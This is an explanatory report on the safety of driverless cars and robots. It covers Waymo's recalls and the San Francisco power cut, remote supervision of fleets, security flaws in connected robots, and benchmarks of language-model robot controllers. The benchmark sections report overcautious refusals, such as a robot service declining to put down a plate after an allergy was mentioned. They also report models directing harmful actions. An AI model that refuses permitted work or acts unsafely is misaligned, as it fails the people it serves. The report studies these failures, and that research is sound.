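Rare scenes are hard to test. Suppose a car with corrected software still enters one of every 500 closed lanes it encounters. The software would have about an 82% chance of passing a test on 100 recorded closures without a mistake, but a fleet that encountered 50 closures a night would enter a closed lane about once every ten nights. Closures also vary. The Phoenix cars missed signs on a ramp, while the Bay Area cars passed between cones from the next lane, so correcting the first problem would not necessarily have prevented the second.

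Reducing one hazard can also increase another. In a simplified model, a car approaching a possible obstacle leaves its lane if

pₕcₕ > p_z c_z,

where pₕ is the estimated probability that the obstacle is real and cₕ the harm of hitting it, while p_z is the probability that the next lane is closed and c_z the harm of entering a closed lane. With a 5% chance of an obstacle and a harm of 100, the left side is 5. With a 40% chance of a closure and a harm of 10, the right side is 4, so the car drives between the cones.

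An engineer can prevent this by raising the harm assigned to entering a closed lane to 20, which makes the right side 8. But the car will then also stay in its lane when the chance of an obstacle is 7%, and sometimes the obstacle will be real and the next lane open. Waymo hasn't published how its software makes this choice, but its remedy for the June recall shifted priorities in the same direction. A car that is too cautious around cones could brake sharply in fast traffic, so a good test would count unnecessary braking as well as work-zone entries.

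Cruise's worst accident, in San Francisco in October 2023, shows how a standard safety response can do harm in an unusual situation. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her too. The software misread the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over to the kerb, which is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the road. This time the car dragged the woman about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and said one reason was that the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country that month and recalled 950 vehicles in November. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later.

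Regression tests run each new version of the software on situations that earlier versions handled correctly, to catch new faults. They can miss faults caused by an interaction between two parts of the software. In the school-bus case, a test of the new prediction method might have shown better forecasts of other vehicles' movements, and a test of the priority-vehicle feature with the old forecasts might have shown no problem. Only a test of the whole system, with a bus that stayed still long enough, would have exposed the fault. Waymo's filing doesn't list the tests the company ran before the August release.

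The problem is harder with learned policies. Retraining changes numbers that the model uses in many situations, so retraining on new examples of work zones can also alter how a car behaves near a broken-down lorry. An engineer can't rule this out by inspecting the changed numbers and has to test the car's behaviour again.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the operator installs new software on a small part of the fleet, compares those cars with the others, and installs it on more cars if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many cars can share a new fault before somebody notices it, but it works well only for frequent faults and poorly for rare ones.

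A small trial could easily have missed the school-bus fault. Police issued 12 citations over 51 days, when about 3,067 cars were running the affected software, or roughly one citation per 13,000 car-days. At that rate, a four-week trial on 300 cars would have produced an average of 0.65 citations, with about a 52% chance of none. Waymo's own monitoring could catch events that police missed, but the first event Waymo knows of happened after it had deployed the August release widely in mid-September.

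A longer trial would help, but only if the cars encounter the right situations. They would meet few school buses during the school holidays and few floods in Phoenix. Operators could choose the first cars so that they cover different cities, roads and times of day, rather than starting wherever is most convenient.

Releasing a repair in stages also leaves the old fault in cars that haven't received it yet. Waymo decided on October 30 to release its school-bus correction early, and the last related citation came on November 14, three days before the correction reached the last car. A small change that only makes cars wait longer might justify a faster release than a major new version. Waymo doesn't publish how many cars it includes at each stage or what result would make it stop a release.

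A rollback returns the fleet to the previous software version. This works only if the operator has kept that version ready and compatible with current maps and servers. A rollback could have removed the school-bus fault, which first appeared in the August release, but it would also have undone that release's improvements. Rollback is less useful for the freeway work-zone problem, because Waymo did not trace it to a single release, and driverless freeway service was so new that there may have been no earlier version that handled closures well.

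When no good version of the software exists, an operator can restrict its vehicles' operating domain, as Waymo did by closing freeways and flood-prone roads to its cars. Central control lets the operator do this quickly. Waymo changed the limits for 3,791 vehicles on the day of the flood, whereas nobody could make thousands of human drivers avoid the same roads that fast. But the limits help only after somebody has recognised the danger and set them in the right place.

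### How the recalls fit with low crash rates

Waymo's low injury-crash rate is consistent with its repeated recalls. The freeway entries and the school-bus incidents described in the recall caused no reported collisions, so the crash rate doesn't include them.

The crash rates are also weakest as evidence about freeways, which the insurance institute's comparison left out. A good record on city streets therefore helps little in judging how dangerous a car is at freeway speed around construction workers.

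Human drivers make these mistakes too. Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped school buses more than 40 million times a school year, or about once every 80,000 miles driven. Waymo's rate may well be lower, although bus drivers' counts and police citations measure different things. Crashes in American work zones kill roughly 900 people a year, and nearly all of these crashes involve human drivers. Nobody has published a rate at which people drive into closed lanes, so it isn't known whether Waymo's cars do this more often.

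Waymo's cars appear to have been involved in about four fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. A shared fault that caused four fatal crashes in one night would have erased that advantage, though even a few such nights would hardly change Waymo's estimate that its cars have prevented hundreds of injuries.

This makes California's decision reasonable even if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers overall. The state acted because the same dangerous behaviour returned after a correction, and it still let the cars drive on the streets where the evidence for their safety is strongest. To judge whether the next remedy works, regulators would need to know how many closures the cars encounter, how many they enter, and the largest number of cars that make the same mistake in one night.

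## How people supervise fleets from a distance

Waymo's remedy for the June freeway recall relied partly on remote staff. Other driverless fleets also have remote staff, although what they can do varies by company.

### Attendants, advisers, remote drivers and fleet controllers

An on-site attendant sits in the machine or stays near it and can intervene manually. A remote adviser responds to a query from the machine, for example by confirming that a traffic light is out, and the machine's software then determines how to move. A remote driver controls the steering and speed directly. A fleet controller can pause the service, close an area or recall machines, but does not guide individual machines.

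In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies who does these jobs. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) adds figures from later correspondence.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay, milliseconds | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
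| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad (medians) | No, apart from a 2 mph tool for leaving a fast lane |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100 to 140, 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to the adviser, 80 back | No |
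| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | No |

Tesla described remote driving as a last resort for moving a badly placed car. It has also used on-site attendants. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* cites a January report that staff were following some Tesla taxis in other cars. Markey's office says Motional typically still had a person in the vehicle to supervise.

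Zoox gave the clearest account of fleet control. It monitors how busy its advisers are. If they are overloaded, it can add staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of available taxis.

Only Waymo's letter gave a staffing figure. About 70 advisers were on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 advisers on duty around the clock provides 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo runs 400,000 trips a week, so each trip gets at most 1.8 minutes of adviser time, which is too little for advisers to be driving the cars for most of the journey.

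In China, Baidu has described a system that lets remote staff take over a stuck taxi. According to Human Progress, a website that promotes evidence of technological progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

Companies use some of the same roles for delivery robots and humanoids. Starship has said its delivery robots travel autonomously almost all the time, with a person able to take over remotely. When 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it offered to have an employee operate the robot remotely for chores it couldn't yet do. Operating the robot takes one person's full attention for the whole chore, so this approach can't come close to Waymo's ratio of vehicles to remote staff.

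Remote help can also supply training data. Motional told Markey that it can train its software on routes its advisers have reviewed. However, the robot experiments described earlier suggest that the gains from human corrections eventually shrink. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These are shares of the total, so they don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

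### How many advisers a fleet needs

The average number of busy advisers is

B = λs,

where λ is the number of requests per minute and s is the minutes each one takes. In an invented case, 3,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute. That makes 3,000 / 120 = 25 requests a minute, which keeps 25 people busy.

If the cars send requests independently, the number of busy advisers has a standard deviation of √25, or 5, so 40 people on duty would nearly always be enough. But if 1,000 cars meet the same problem and send requests within five minutes, handling those requests as they arrive, at 200 a minute, would take 200 people. If the operator has 70 people on duty and 25 are handling ordinary requests, the other 45 will take about 22 minutes to handle the 1,000 requests. Cars that stop while they wait can block other cars, which may then send requests too.

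An operator can't easily staff for such a peak, because it would have to pay 160 people to sit idle on an ordinary day. It can call in extra staff, but they may arrive after the peak has passed. The alternatives are to reduce how often the cars request help or to take some cars off the road early.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic signals were dark by noon. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

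Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in some cases a car sent a request to an adviser to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

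The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or return them to its depots.

The commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 such stops in the area, almost two per car. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistakenly counted each stop as a separate car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that, by Waymo's count, emergency workers moved two more.

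The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic or other drivers' behaviour. It also does not show how long each stop lasted. Waymo's representatives declined to give the city that information at a hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo could certainly have withdrawn the cars sooner, but the rule that made every car wait for confirmation was part of the system's design. Although the rule made sense as a precaution for one car, it led to a common-cause failure when hundreds of cars needed confirmation from the same people.

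Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about traffic lights that are out spike. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had considered worthwhile. To evaluate the change, Waymo would need to count both stopped cars and mistakes at junctions where the lights are out.

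At the March hearing, Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it couldn't say how many people it had added. KQED reported that San Francisco's mayor asked the state for tighter rules after Waymo cars were involved in another traffic breakdown on July 4, 2026. CBS News linked that breakdown to the city's fireworks celebration, and a tool for marking power cuts wouldn't necessarily help with holiday crowds.

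### When emergency crews need a car to move

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The busiest period was from 6 to 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new rides evidently did not clear the streets straight away.

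A stalled Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, even though the city had already sent messages telling operators to avoid the area. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

SFMTA warns that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut using its records. The records probably miss some incidents, since staff had more urgent work than writing reports. The city documented at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved driverless cars, while Waymo knew of two.

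Firefighters who find a driverless car in their way first try to direct it with hand signals. If that doesn't work, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone and speaker. If remote staff can't move the car, the company can release it so a firefighter can drive it away. This last step won't work the same way for Tesla's Cybercab or Zoox's taxi, because neither has a steering wheel. Crews would have to rely on remote staff or find a way to push or tow the car.

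The hotline had already failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. KQED reports that a state law required operators, by July 1, 2026, to let emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds. That would be much faster than 53 minutes, but the person who answers still needs a way to move the car.

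### Experiments on attention and delay

A remote adviser usually joins a scene without having seen what just happened. In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long people take to understand traffic. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between one and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and judge their relative speeds. Participants' accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

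The participants watched from a driver's viewpoint, and advisers have other tools, so these times don't apply exactly to advisers. An adviser can also answer a simple question, such as whether a signal is dark, without working out the speed of every car. Still, the experiment suggests that someone who has just joined can't reliably judge a gap in fast traffic within a second or two.

Delay matters most for remote drivers. Markey's report cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, who tested 28 people in a driving simulator. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. At 30 mph, a car travels four metres in that time. Tesla's limit of 10 mph makes delay much less dangerous by cutting that distance to 1.3 metres, but that is still far enough to hit someone standing beside the car.

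In an experiment Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them to new targets while handling other tasks. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people perform worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the invented fleet of 3,000 cars would need 25 / 0.7, or about 36, advisers on an ordinary day.

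Waymo's advisers answer one request and then return to a common pool, rather than watching a fixed group of cars, so the experiment doesn't test Waymo's system directly. One adviser can serve many more machines than the experiment suggests. But advisers can't correct a mistake that the car doesn't detect. A car that mistakes a closed freeway lane for an open one, the kind of error that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways, may never send a request.

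### When stopping is not safe

If a driverless car loses its connection or can't complete a trip, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest position it can reach. It may pull off a freeway, park at the kerb or, if nothing better is possible, stop in its lane. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles don't depend on remote staff to stay safe, and several described such a manoeuvre.

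The safest place to stop depends on the surroundings, and a railway crossing is one of the worst. American crossing signals must normally give at least 20 seconds' warning of a train. If an adviser picks up the car's request at once but needs seven seconds to understand the scene, as few as 13 seconds remain to answer and move the car. The software therefore has to keep the car off the crossing until there is room on the far side, and get it clear of the tracks before requesting advice.

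A wheeled warehouse robot can usually cut power to its motors and stay where it is, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright. If it loses power while holding a box a metre above the floor, the box will land in less than half a second, and the robot may fall too. It would be safer for the robot to put down the load and lower its body into a stable position before cutting the power, though even this may not be safe if it is holding a person.

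A stop that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when hundreds make it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised this concern about earthquakes, floods and fires, and noted that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo says its cars can still find a place to pull over after losing contact. In a large emergency, though, a row of correctly parked cars could narrow an evacuation route, and nobody could move them remotely until the network came back.

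### Do advisers drive the cars?

Waymo argues convincingly that its remote staff don't drive its cars. The software can reject their suggestions, and most of its requests for help are resolved before anyone replies. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including whether the staff's work counted as assistance or remote driving, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's guidance. The exception is a tool that lets US staff prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph from a fast lane onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

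An adviser can affect safety without touching the controls. Markey's report describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an adviser gave it incorrect information. The software can reject bad advice, but that didn't prevent the violation. The report suggests that delay or unfamiliarity with American road rules may have contributed, but gives no evidence of either. Its broader concern about delays of milliseconds is more relevant to remote driving than to advising a car that is stopped or can brake by itself.

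None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff help. According to Futurism, Cummings told Wired that companies hide the figure because it would show how limited their systems are. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says a raw count would mislead, since many requests need no answer and the rate per mile is falling.

Waymo is right that a raw count of requests for help would be a poor measure of autonomy, because a car that requests help unnecessarily could be safer than one that never does. But an operator could separately report the requests that left a car unable to proceed, how long those cars waited, and the longest queue of the month. A city could use these figures to determine whether the fleet could cope with another power cut, and they would reveal little about how the software works.

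Waymo claimed that data on its December stops was confidential, then published the total three weeks later. It said that publishing the total did not waive its confidentiality claim over similar data in its regular reports to the state. In February 2026, San Francisco's emergency planners still had no access to the records of where the cars had stopped or for how long.

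## Security research and laboratory safety tests

The connections that let remote staff stop or redirect a fleet can also let an intruder in. Security researchers look for these vulnerabilities, often on machines they own, and normally tell the manufacturer before they publish. Their disclosures rarely establish whether anyone has used a vulnerability, only what an intruder could have done with it.

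### Vacuums, walking robots and cars

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, listen through the microphones and generate floor plans of strangers' homes. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) adds that the flaw allowed remote control of the machines.

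DJI said it had identified the fault in late January and repaired it on its servers in early February, according to Particle's *DJI Vacuum Vulnerability Gave One Researcher Access to 7,000 Home Robots Worldwide*. Some problems apparently remained, including access to video without the security PIN, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*. Azdoufal reportedly received a $30,000 reward, but DJI confirmed only that it had paid a researcher.

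Azdoufal reported what he found, but other intruders have been hostile. In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs vacuums in several American homes, drove them around and shouted abuse through the speakers.

A hacked humanoid can do more damage than a hacked robot vacuum. In September 2025, researchers disclosed security flaws in two four-legged and two humanoid models made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that an intruder could gain complete control of a robot, which could then take over others nearby without further help from the intruder. There is no public count of the robots exposed.

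The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. In July the company told them a fix might take years, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the Texas security group AHA!'s record of one of the flaws. Nine days after the public disclosure, Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would soon release an update, as Pandaily (2025) reported. On October 7, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw it was tracking.

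Unitree had already faced questions that April about a backdoor in one of its robots. It replied that newer models, including the Go2, were unaffected, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). The Go2 was one of the four models in the September disclosure. Those flaws were different, so Unitree's reply may have been accurate, but it did not show whether the newer robots were secure.

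Unitree responded better to new flaws in its G1 humanoid in 2026. Within about two months of the report, it fixed a faulty ownership check on its servers that had let one owner reach other people's robots, and it paid a $5,000 reward, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. The flaws in the robot's own software were harder to fix, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* could not verify a corrected version when the researcher published them on August 27.

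Ordinary cars have had similar problems. In November 2024, the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah found a flaw in Subaru's connected-car service that exposed millions of vehicles in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could locate a car, see where it had been over the past year, unlock it and start it. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day and said nobody had accessed customer information without authorisation.

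In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could remotely disable a Jeep's transmission on a highway and its brakes at low speed. Nearly nine months after they first shared their research with Fiat Chrysler, the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners USB drives to install the repair.

In these cases, fixing a central server took days or weeks and protected every machine at once, while flaws in the machines themselves remained unfixed for much longer.

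### How one flaw reaches a whole fleet

When a command arrives through a shared account system, the server should check who sent it and whether that person may control that particular robot. DJI's servers failed at the second check. Without that check, a stolen login exposes every robot on the system instead of one household's. Each robot the company sells then adds to what an intruder can reach, and the flaw is no harder to exploit.

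An update channel is more dangerous still, because an intruder who can send a false update can change how every machine behaves long after the connection has closed. The usual defence is a digital signature. The maker calculates a short fingerprint H of the update file and uses a private key to produce a signature from it,

s = Sign(private key, H).

Each robot holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. It calculates the fingerprint again and installs the file only if

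Verify(public key, H, s) = true.

Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, so the check fails. But an intruder who steals the private key can sign a false update that every robot will accept as genuine, so makers often keep signing keys in separate hardware and require more than one person to approve a release.

Signatures also complicate rollback. An old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so a well-protected robot won't install any version older than its current one. But an operator whose latest release makes cars pass stopped school buses may want the old version back. The operator can re-sign the old software under a new version number if it prepared for this beforehand.

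Separate credentials limit how many robots an intruder can control. Each robot should have its own key, and an operator can also divide control of the fleet among several accounts. If 4,000 cars are split into 20 equal groups, each with its own account, someone who steals one account can control only 200 cars. The operator can still use a single account to stop every car, while keeping the power to move them divided. That account would be a risk too, since the San Francisco power cut showed how much trouble hundreds of stationary cars can cause.

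The last safeguard is a limit on speed and force, built into the robot and applied to every command. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is E = ½mv², so a 5-kilogram arm carries 10 joules at 2 metres a second but only about 0.6 joules at half a metre a second. The limit has to run on hardware that can't be altered over the network, because an intruder who controlled the main computer could raise a limit stored there. The limit doesn't protect privacy, since a slow robot vacuum can still film a bedroom.

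### Testing whether a model recognises danger

A robot that accepts commands only from its owner can still do harm, because the owner may ask for something dangerous without realising it. Researchers have also induced robots run by language models to accept harmful commands.

Semantic-safety benchmarks test whether a model recognises when the objects involved make an action dangerous. For example, lowering a phone into a bowl of water could damage the phone, although the movement is much the same as lowering an apple into an empty bowl. In the simplest design, the model receives an image and an instruction, and judges whether following the instruction would be dangerous. Its score is the share of its judgements that are correct.

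Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced ASIMOV, the best-known family of these tests, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. For one part of ASIMOV, they altered real images to include something undesirable and paired each with a context and an instruction that might or might not be acceptable. They also tested "constitutions", written rules that a model receives along with its task, and ways of amending those rules automatically.

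Google DeepMind's researchers expanded the benchmark six months later. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based the scenarios on American hospital injury reports and lists of robots' physical limits. ASIMOV-2.0 has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model names the likeliest injury and its severity, then judges how a proposed action would change the risk.
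- 287 generated videos of five to ten seconds, in which a safe scene turns dangerous. The model has to find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.
- 164 generated images, each with a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model points to the objects it may handle, and fails if any point lands on a forbidden one.

The best models of September 2025 named the most likely injury about 92% of the time. They did much worse on videos and on questions about actions, where the top score was 74%. On the images, models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Letting a model reason for longer reduced these violations, but a robot may not have time for that when a person is walking towards it.

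Newer models do far better on similar questions. Google released its planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026, and *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported large gains in following safety instructions and noticing people. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an analysis on the website of a company that sells customer-service AI, repeats the scores.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting a person within 1 metre |
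|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google's previous robotics model did worse than two general-purpose models, so models built for robotics aren't necessarily better at judging safety. The detection scores don't distinguish between missing a person and detecting one who isn't there, although missing someone is far worse.

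Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs other software. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) says the test measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when unsure. The announcement gives no scores, which Google reports in a separate safety document.

### RoboRisk: testing what robots do

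A model can correctly answer a question about a hot pan and still direct a robot to hand the pan to someone. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboRisk, a benchmark that runs 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical arm, each to completion. The university researchers do not work for any company whose model they tested.

Some tasks are dangerous as requested, and the robot should refuse them. Others need a safer plan, such as carrying a cup of water around a laptop instead of over it. In a third group, something changes partway through, as when a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. The remaining tasks involve misleading text in the scene or information from an earlier request, such as an allergy.

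The researchers judged each run as harmful, safely successful, or safe but incomplete. They counted potential harm as well, so carrying a knife over a person's hand was a harmful run even if the knife didn't fall. The harm rate is

harmful runs / all runs.

Researchers tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, first without extra protection and then with their own safety system, LEASH. They ran each simulated task three times for each model and condition, and each physical task once.

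| Model | Simulation, unprotected | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical arm, unprotected | Physical arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
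| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The researchers designed nearly every task to contain a trap, so these figures aren't accident rates for ordinary work. The traps were everyday hazards, though. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The unprotected models did worst on tasks that needed a safer plan, which suggests that they seldom search for one unless told to.

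LEASH gives the model a written safety policy and has a second, faster model review its decisions. The reviewer considers the request before planning starts, each movement before it begins, and each release of the gripper or pour of liquid just before it happens. It looks at the current camera images and gives a safety score s between 0 and 1. The software allows the step only if

s > τ,

where τ is a threshold for that kind of review. In simulation, this added only 1.7% to the average time of a run with OpenAI's two stronger models. An ordinary language model used as the reviewer took about 20 seconds for each decision, and a task needed ten or more.

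The absence of harm in 13 runs is encouraging, but if the runs were independent, a true harm rate of up to about 21% would be compatible with that result at 95% confidence. The simulated result for GPT-6 Astra, no harm in 276 runs, is much stronger evidence. If the three runs of a task tend to end the same way, though, the effective sample is closer to 92 independent runs, which gives an upper bound of about 3%. The researchers also judged the outcomes by hand, on a benchmark built alongside the system it tested.

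A robot system can have a low harm rate because it does very little. Zhu and colleagues ran the Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, on an adapted set of simulated tasks. It caused no harm in 39 runs but achieved a safe success in only 28% of them. For example, it would not put down a plate after the user mentioned a peanut allergy.

The better models had a milder form of this problem around people. With LEASH, four of them safely completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks. None of the four completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. Refusing may be the right choice for now, but a kitchen assistant would eventually have to do both tasks.

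Robots should sometimes decline harmless requests as well, for example when an instruction is ambiguous or the object is out of reach. PurSec Lab's *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* tests this and reports that no approach fully solves it.

Most of these tests measure judgement better than motion. RoboRisk covers some of both. Part of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unsteady movement. Both models struck the tabletop in physical trials, and Grok 4.7 also hit the camera on the robot's wrist. Zhu and colleagues left GPT-6 Luna out of the main physical tests to protect the robot and its operators. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests the two abilities separately, with eight vision-language-action models tested on physical safety and two other models on semantic judgement.

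### Keeping a safe distance

Engineers usually put simpler protections beneath the learned policy, so that safety near people doesn't depend on the policy choosing correctly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design in which the model reasons about danger and separate low-level systems prevent collisions.

Speed-and-separation monitoring slows or stops a robot as a person approaches. Sensors measure the distance between them, and the controller compares it with the shortest distance at which the robot could still stop in time. A simplified version of the formula in the international guidance for robots that work near people is

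S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + b + m.

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, t_r the time the system takes to react and t_s the time the robot takes to stop. The braking distance is b, and m is a margin for measurement errors and an outstretched arm.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, a standard assumption, and the robot's arm moves towards the person at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops in another 0.3, travelling 0.15 metres as it brakes. With a margin of 0.2 metres,

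S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

If the arm slows to a quarter of that speed and brakes equally hard, the required distance falls to about 0.51 metres. The robot can then keep working slowly while someone stands beside it, instead of stopping whenever a person enters the room.

Reaction time matters even more than the robot's speed. Utomo reports that the live-video version of Gemini Robotics ER 2 accepts one image a second. If the system had to wait a full second for the next image, the movement of the person and the arm during that time would add 2.6 metres to S, bringing it to about 3.7 metres. A robot that needed that much space would rarely be able to move in an ordinary kitchen.

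Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person comes near and restarts it when the area is clear. This could be a useful extra layer of protection, but Google doesn't offer it as the main one. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the feature in its robot models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. Safety-rated controls for industrial robots typically have to keep the chance of a dangerous failure below one in a million per hour, and a score of 93% on a set of test questions doesn't measure that chance.

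### Limiting the force of contact

Some robots work so close to people that occasional contact is unavoidable. Their controllers limit how hard they can press or strike. The permitted force depends on the part of the body. International guidance suggests up to 140 newtons for a hand trapped against a surface and up to 65 for the face.

For a brief collision, engineers can turn a force limit F into a speed limit,

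v = F / √(μk),

where k is the stiffness of that part of the body and μ combines the moving masses of the robot and the person. Suppose the effective mass is 10 kilograms for the robot's arm and 40 for the person's chest. Then

μ = 1 / (1/10 + 1/40) = 8 kilograms.

With a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact, the speed v is about 0.63 metres per second.

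The force limit assumes a blunt surface, so a robot holding a knife can cause a serious cut with a force well within the limit. A controller that measures only force can't distinguish a knife from a spoon, and a robot whose model can distinguish them may still carry the knife over somebody's hand.

### Filters that change unsafe commands

A safety filter checks each command from the policy and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest safe one. A common version uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the robot is in a safe state and zero at the boundary. The filter chooses the command u that minimises

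‖u − u_policy‖²

while ensuring that

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The condition lets the robot approach the boundary, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. The constant α determines how gradually the robot slows down.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.2 metres from a person's hand. If d is the distance between them in metres, h = d − 0.2. With α set to 2 per second and the hand still, the robot's speed towards the hand can't exceed 2(d − 0.2). At 0.7 metres the limit is 1 metre a second, and at 0.3 metres it is 0.2 metres a second. If the policy outputs a speed of 0.8 metres a second towards the hand when the robot is 0.3 metres away, the filter reduces it to 0.2. If the hand is moving towards the robot at 0.5 metres a second at the same distance, the filter makes the robot back away at 0.3 metres a second.

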